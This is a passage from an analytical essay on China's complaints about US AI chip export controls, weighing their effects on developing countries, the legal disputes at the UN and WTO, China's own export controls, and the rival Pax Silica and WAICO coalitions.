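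The owners have a stronger complaint. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, argues that South-East Asia's data-centre boom was tied to Chinese demand and that its financiers now stand to lose money. Nvidia has told partners in the region that it is temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). The new rule plainly caused this disruption outside China, though so far it affects one region and is supposed to be temporary.

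Demand from AI data centres was the main cause of the worst chip shortage of 2026. The large memory makers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, moved production towards HBM to meet it. That left less ordinary memory for phones and computers, and prices rose steeply around the world. Export controls did not start this shortage, but they may have affected it in two opposite ways. US limits on chipmaking equipment slow the growth of Chinese memory makers such as CXMT, which could otherwise have added supply. Limits on HBM sales to China leave more of it for everyone else. It is hard to tell which effect is larger.

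The global part of China's claim is therefore weak for the period before November 2026 and plausible on a small scale since then. A proper test would compare prices and delivery times outside China with what they would have been without the controls. It would also have to separate out the effect of China's own export controls on minerals that chipmakers need.

### What limits access in poorer countries

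Developing countries give export controls little prominence when they list the obstacles they face. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, spoke at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) lists gaps in connectivity, energy, computing power, finance, skills and the ability to test AI systems. It calls for mandatory technology transfer but does not mention export controls, although China is a member. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* describes a similar list in the summary by the meeting's co-chairs. However, most developing countries could still buy advanced chips without an American licence in July, so they had less reason to complain about the controls.

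Cost alone would keep most developing countries far behind. Brazil, one of the richer ones, plans to spend 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) on AI over four years, according to *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai. If it spent all of that on renting B300s at November's price, it could keep about 16,000 running for the four years. Epoch AI rates a B300 at about 2.5 H100s, so the whole budget would rent about half as much computing power as Horinger has, with nothing left for staff, data or electricity in Brazil's own data centres.

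Computing power is of limited use without supporting institutions and planning, which a chip licence would not provide. The UN panel describes an AI system in India that has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The system saved patients' sight because a care network already existed to treat the people it identified. The panel also reports that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

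Licences matter more to middle-income countries that can afford large data centres, the group the November rule covers. Yao argues that export controls and technology alliances may limit the policy choices of small and medium-sized countries and make cooperation more expensive. The rule offers some support for this. It favours American cloud companies over local ones. According to Garcia Herrero, it also requires chipmakers such as TSMC to get a licence to make chips designed in the four South-East Asian countries, which affects those countries' chances of developing their own industry.

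In Malaysia, though, the first users to lose access will probably be Chinese. Data centres there and elsewhere in the region had counted on renting to Chinese companies and are now looking for American customers instead, which suggests that local demand was never large enough to fill the buildings. Local users may find computing cheaper for a while, but over several years they could be worse off if investors stop building.

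Malaysia also has Chinese suppliers. Yao reports that a Malaysian company, Skyvast Cloud, runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's models, and that a national laboratory has adapted models from Z.AI. This weakens the claim that American licences shut a country out of AI. But Huawei cannot make enough chips for China, so it is unlikely to supply many other countries on a large scale soon.

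There is less evidence for Indonesia and Brazil, because BIS has probably decided few applications from either country yet. President Lula has repeatedly criticised monopoly in AI, according to Yao, but he was criticising the big technology companies, not the licensing system. Comparing Indonesia with the Philippines, or Brazil with Colombia, over the next year or two would help show the new requirement's effect, since it does not cover the Philippines or Colombia. The evidence so far supports a modest version of China's third claim: licences add an obstacle for countries that can afford the chips, but shortages of money, electricity and skills remain larger obstacles for most countries.

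### Withheld models and downloadable ones

A country that cannot buy many chips can still use a model that runs on someone else's chips. But the US government held up foreign access to Claude Fable 5 soon after the US developer Anthropic released it for general use on 9 June 2026. This gives China a better example for its objection than any chip rule does. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists a commentary Kerry published on 1 July, in whose title the measure is called an "embargo" on Anthropic's latest models.

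Anthropic already refused to serve China, so the foreign customers who stood to lose access were mainly in other countries, including American allies. This comes close to China's description of a state that can deny a key technology to everyone else. The episode did not lead to a lasting ban on foreign access to American AI, and Anthropic has since released a public successor, Fable 5.2. But customers abroad now have reason to worry that it could happen again.

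Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer some protection against this because, as the UN panel points out, their developers cannot revoke access to them. Moonshot released one such model, Kimi K3, on 17 July and said it rivals the leading American models on some tasks. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models are spreading abroad. Chip scarcity may have helped. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, by Hugging Face, which hosts many of these models, links the shortage to the rise of Chinese open models that need less computing power.

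K3 is expensive to run. Its 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill the memory of ten B300s, which cost about $630,000 a year to rent at November's price. A ministry or a large bank could afford that, but a small company could not. Compressing the model would reduce the cost, and smaller, less capable open models run on a single machine.

Most users would therefore need a cloud company to run K3 for them. Moonshot has been negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to host it in return for up to 30 per cent of the revenue, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). If those talks succeed, many people in poorer countries will use China's best-known open model through American data centres. Nobody seems to have counted how many users in those countries depend on American models that the US government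 could withhold, or how many of them could afford to run a Chinese one instead.

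## How the United States and its allies answer

The United States responds mostly by citing security. Critics of China add that it restricts exports too, and Western governments reject the UN concept of "unilateral coercive measures" that China relies on. The United States has also built a coalition around its own supply chains while rejecting global rules for AI. European governments accept parts of the American position and dispute others.

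### The security argument

When BIS introduced the chip controls in October 2022, it said that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, responded directly to the Chinese complaint in an April 2023 speech, calling the controls "tailored measures" and denying that they were a "technology blockade". He also said they did not target emerging economies. That claim is harder to defend now that sellers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia and Brazil.

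The controls affect civilian companies because the chips are general-purpose. The same cluster can train a shopping assistant or a system that selects military targets, and officials in Washington cannot see which. US officials also cite "military-civil fusion", a Chinese policy of sharing technology between companies and the armed forces. BIS therefore restricts the computing power itself instead of relying on buyers' promises about its use.

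There is some evidence that the Chinese military buys such chips. *Silicon Twist* (Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, 2022), a study for Georgetown University, identified 97 AI chips in the military's public purchase records from 2020, nearly all of American design. But smugglers could supply 97 chips under almost any export control. Controls are better at stopping the clusters of tens of thousands of chips that developers need to train the most capable models, because clusters that large are much harder to hide. The security case for controls is therefore strongest if a lead in general AI is itself a security matter.

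Statements by some American officials are strong evidence for China's view that the chip controls are about more than weapons. Three weeks before the first controls, Sullivan said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House called denying computing power to adversaries "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave a commercial reason for selling China weaker chips, saying he wanted its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack".

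The Dutch government also gave mixed reasons when it announced its limits on chipmaking machines in 2023. It wanted to keep Dutch goods out of foreign weapons, but also to avoid strategic dependence and preserve Dutch technological leadership.

China replies that the United States is overstretching national security, a charge it repeated in October 2026 over a US order on DeepSeek. In late July, the Department of Homeland Security had told federal civilian agencies to remove and stop buying DeepSeek's products and other companies' products developed using DeepSeek. It published a notice of the order on 19 October. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports the department's concerns that DeepSeek's servers are in China and that Chinese authorities could access sensitive American data. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to "politicizing" science and trade.

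The Ministry of Commerce called the order a "typical act of overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Xinhua described the order as covering AI products from Chinese companies in general, a broader scope than Chan describes.

This order is easier to defend than the chip controls, because a government that chooses its own software does not stop anyone else from developing AI. China makes similar choices. In 2023 its cyberspace regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying from Micron, an American memory-chip maker. The charge of overstretching is stronger against the part of the order that covers other companies' products, because an American company can run DeepSeek's downloadable models on its own servers without sending data to China. A hidden flaw in the model could still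 be a risk.

### China's own export controls

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, lets the government blacklist foreign buyers and require licences for military and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). It also permits retaliation against countries that "abuse" export controls to harm China. In June 2026 the commerce ministry used the law to add ten American organisations, including the drone maker Red Cat, to its export control list, citing national security and non-proliferation, according to Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026).

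China has the most leverage in rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, missiles and chipmaking machines. It refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Rare-earth refining therefore fits China's idea of a technological monopoly about as well as chipmaking does.

In April 2025 China's commerce ministry began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. In October it added five more and extended its controls to some goods made abroad. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) notes that the terms resembled those of American rules. Foreign manufacturers would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. The ministry planned to review applications case by case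 when the materials were for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses.

This is long-arm jurisdiction in the same sense as the American foreign direct product rule. The ministry defended it as a response to the risk of diversion and to an American rule of 29 September that extended restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

Most of these controls are now on hold. China paused the October rules for a year after Xi and Trump met in South Korea, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Rift notes that the April licensing remains in force. China has also paused a general ban on sending the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. That pause lasts until 27 January, but a ban on dual-use exports to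 American military users remains, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

China is now preparing to control AI exports as well. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) already lists technologies that companies may not export and a larger number that they may export only with permission. On 16 October 2026 the ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Chan (2026) reports in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* that, under the proposal, companies could not export the core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data. Exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, could also face restrictions.

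Chinese officials defend the proposal as lawful and limited. The ministry called it routine and said it targets no country, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The newspaper also quotes Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, who points out that the United States, the EU and Japan all manage technology exports.

Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the draft controls exclude technology already public through open-source releases, so foreigners could keep using the published version of K3. Foreign customers could also keep using Chinese models through apps and online services. Other exports of open-source AI might qualify for automatic licences. The public could comment until 15 November, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since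 the day the draft appeared.

China's claim to target no country is less convincing for its controls as a whole, since its ban on gallium and germanium named the United States. Pausing controls as part of a trade deal also weakens the security rationale, because the deal does not make a metal less dangerous in foreign weapons. The same criticism applies to the United States, which suspended its rule on subsidiaries as part of the same truce.

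China had already accepted export controls on AI models in its Safety Framework (measure 4.1.2(f)). In the 2026 draft, the ministry goes further and justifies controls on large models as a way to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. It also lists AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities as a technology to control. China therefore accepts that a general-purpose AI system can be a security matter, which is the main premise of the American case. It can still argue that American controls are too broad, but it cannot easily argue that commercial AI is outside the proper scope of national security.

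### The legal dispute

Western governments reject the UN resolutions on unilateral coercive measures. The United States says that every state may decide with whom it trades, and that sanctions are a peaceful alternative to force. EU governments, which also impose sanctions, say that theirs comply with international law and target those responsible for wrongdoing. Both object that the resolutions treat measures as suspect merely because the Security Council did not authorise them. Russia and China can veto any such authorisation, so accepting this principle would let them block Western sanctions.

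General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and international law contains no general duty to trade. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that an American embargo on Nicaragua did not breach the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs, but did violate a treaty of friendship between the two countries. A government challenging a trade restriction therefore usually needs to point to a specific treaty.

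States have never agreed on a definition of coercive measures, and whether export controls count depends on the definition used. One common definition covers economic pressure meant to make another state change its policy. The chip controls fit it poorly, because BIS is trying to deny China a capability and has not offered to lift the controls if China adopts a particular policy. A broader definition, covering any economic harm imposed without UN approval, would include the chip controls, but it would also include China's rare-earth controls.

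A 2023 EU law defines economic coercion as a foreign country using or threatening trade restrictions to make the EU or a member state change its policy. The EU wrote the law after China blocked Lithuanian goods in a dispute over Taiwan. BIS's warning to governments that "tolerate evasion" of its chip rules would come close to meeting that definition if it were directed at a European government. The EU has also objected for decades to American sanctions that reach European companies, and since 1996 it has forbidden those companies to comply with some US measures against Cuba. European governments therefore share part of China's complaint about long-arm jurisdiction, although they reject the UN resolutions.

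China's main treaty claim is DS615, a complaint it filed against the American chip controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2022. The complaint relies partly on a rule of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) that forbids most export restrictions other than taxes. A licence requirement with a presumption of denial is plainly such a restriction, so the American defence depends on an exception.

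The United States invokes Article XXI of the GATT, which lets a member take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must concern nuclear materials or military supplies, or respond to a war "or other emergency in international relations". The United States argues that each country judges for itself whether its action qualifies, so no WTO panel may review the decision.

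WTO panels have rejected that reading. In 2019 a panel ruled that it could check whether an emergency existed, and accepted Russia's claim that its conflict with Ukraine was one. Three days before China filed its complaint, other panels ruled that American tariffs on steel and aluminium did not meet the conditions for the security exception. The United States rejected those rulings. The EU argued in the Russian case that panels may review security claims, so it agrees with China on this point.

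The chip controls are more likely to qualify for the exception than the steel tariffs were, because it also covers goods supplied "directly or indirectly" to a military establishment. The United States would still have to explain why it approves H200 sales to companies that the Pentagon lists as military. No panel has ruled on these questions, and the complaint appears never to have gone beyond consultations, the talks that must come before a panel.

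China's commerce ministry said it was defending its interests by legal means. Even a WTO victory might achieve little. The United States has blocked appointments to the organization's appeals body since 2017, so a losing government can stall a ruling indefinitely by appealing. A win could also set a precedent against China's own export controls. In 2014, China lost a WTO case over its rare-earth export quotas, which it had defended under an exception for conserving resources.

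### Pax Silica and WAICO

The US government published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, three days before China published its own. In it, the government complained that Chinese companies had influenced international bodies, particularly on standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and told American diplomats to promote innovation in those bodies and "counter authoritarian influence". It also offered American AI to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", and recommended using the foreign direct product rule and tariffs against allies that sell China what the United States will not. These policies are very close to what China means by drawing ideological lines.

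American officials are also wary of global AI rules in general. "We totally reject global governance of AI," said Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. The next day the United States joined China and dozens of other countries in signing the summit's declaration, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). The declaration contained only voluntary measures, so signing it did not contradict Kratsios's statement.

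The EU does not share this rejection. At the UN dialogue on AI in Geneva in July, the American representative spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth. Tanner and colleagues report that the European Commission's Roberto Viola asked for an independent scientific basis for policy and warned against a race to the bottom. The EU also regulates AI through its AI Act.

The United States prefers coalitions that it leads. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group of states that coordinates supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. Ten partners joined at its June 2026 summit, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan, bringing the total to 24. The founding declaration is not binding. The State Department has offered grants of $1 million to $50 million for a system that would verify the origin of chips and minerals and speed their shipment, starting with a trial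 in Panama.

The 29 founders of WAICO, China's alternative, signed their agreement three weeks after the Pax Silica summit. No Western country was among them. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and 10 African and 12 Asian countries. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), members will promote international cooperation on AI and try to make it "beneficial, safe and fair".

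Xi presented the organisation as a response to the Global South. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the signing, called it a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI, which is close to China's objection, although China is itself one of that handful.

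It is not yet clear what WAICO or Pax Silica can achieve. In a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, some AI policy specialists called WAICO an optics exercise without clear commitments. Several also asked what Pax Silica offers its members, since it has no public roadmap. After the hold on Fable 5, many of those members wanted assurances that they could keep using American models. The specialists also said that WAICO had few African participants, but ten of its founders are African, which is more than a third of the total.

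The Initiative objects to "exclusive groups" only when they exist to obstruct other countries' AI development. WAICO does not meet that test, because nothing in its stated aims would keep technology from anyone. Pax Silica comes closer, because the State Department says that members should protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern", which in practice includes China. But the group issues no export licences, and a plan to buy minerals outside China does not stop China from developing AI. The older arrangement in which the United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict exports of chipmaking machines fits China's description much better.

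Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and WAICO within a month, so membership of one does not rule out the other. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership of WAICO in Shanghai. Kazakhstan's membership of Pax Silica also counts against the charge that the group divides countries along ideological lines, since Kazakhstan is not a liberal democracy, though it does have minerals that the other members want. A stricter division could still develop, for instance if the United States required countries to leave WAICO to get access to its best chips or models.

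### How analysts read the Initiative

Some Western analysts read the Initiative mainly as a defence of China's own access to AI. Soon after it was published, Sihao Huang, then a doctoral student at Oxford, argued in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* that China wanted to win support among developing countries while resisting American limits on its chip industry. He traced China's complaint to a position paper it issued in November 2022, a month after the first chip controls. The paper condemned "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technological development. In July 2023 China's UN ambassador accused "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs".

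The timing supports Huang, and so does the fact that Chinese ministries said nothing in November 2026 about the developing countries that now need American licences. Two of those countries, Indonesia and Brazil, are founding members of WAICO. But China's complaint can be self-interested and still be correct, and Huang concedes that its case for including developing countries is powerful. He advises Western governments to make those countries their own offer of fair and safe access to AI.

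Huang also sees common ground in the rest of the Initiative. China proposed testing AI systems according to their level of risk, keeping them under human control and preventing terrorists from misusing them, much as the United States, Britain and the EU had proposed. Two weeks later, in Britain, China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. Chan reports that by October 2026 the two governments were working on a system to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Each was also preparing new export controls at the time, which suggests that they can cooperate on safety without first settling the dispute over chips.
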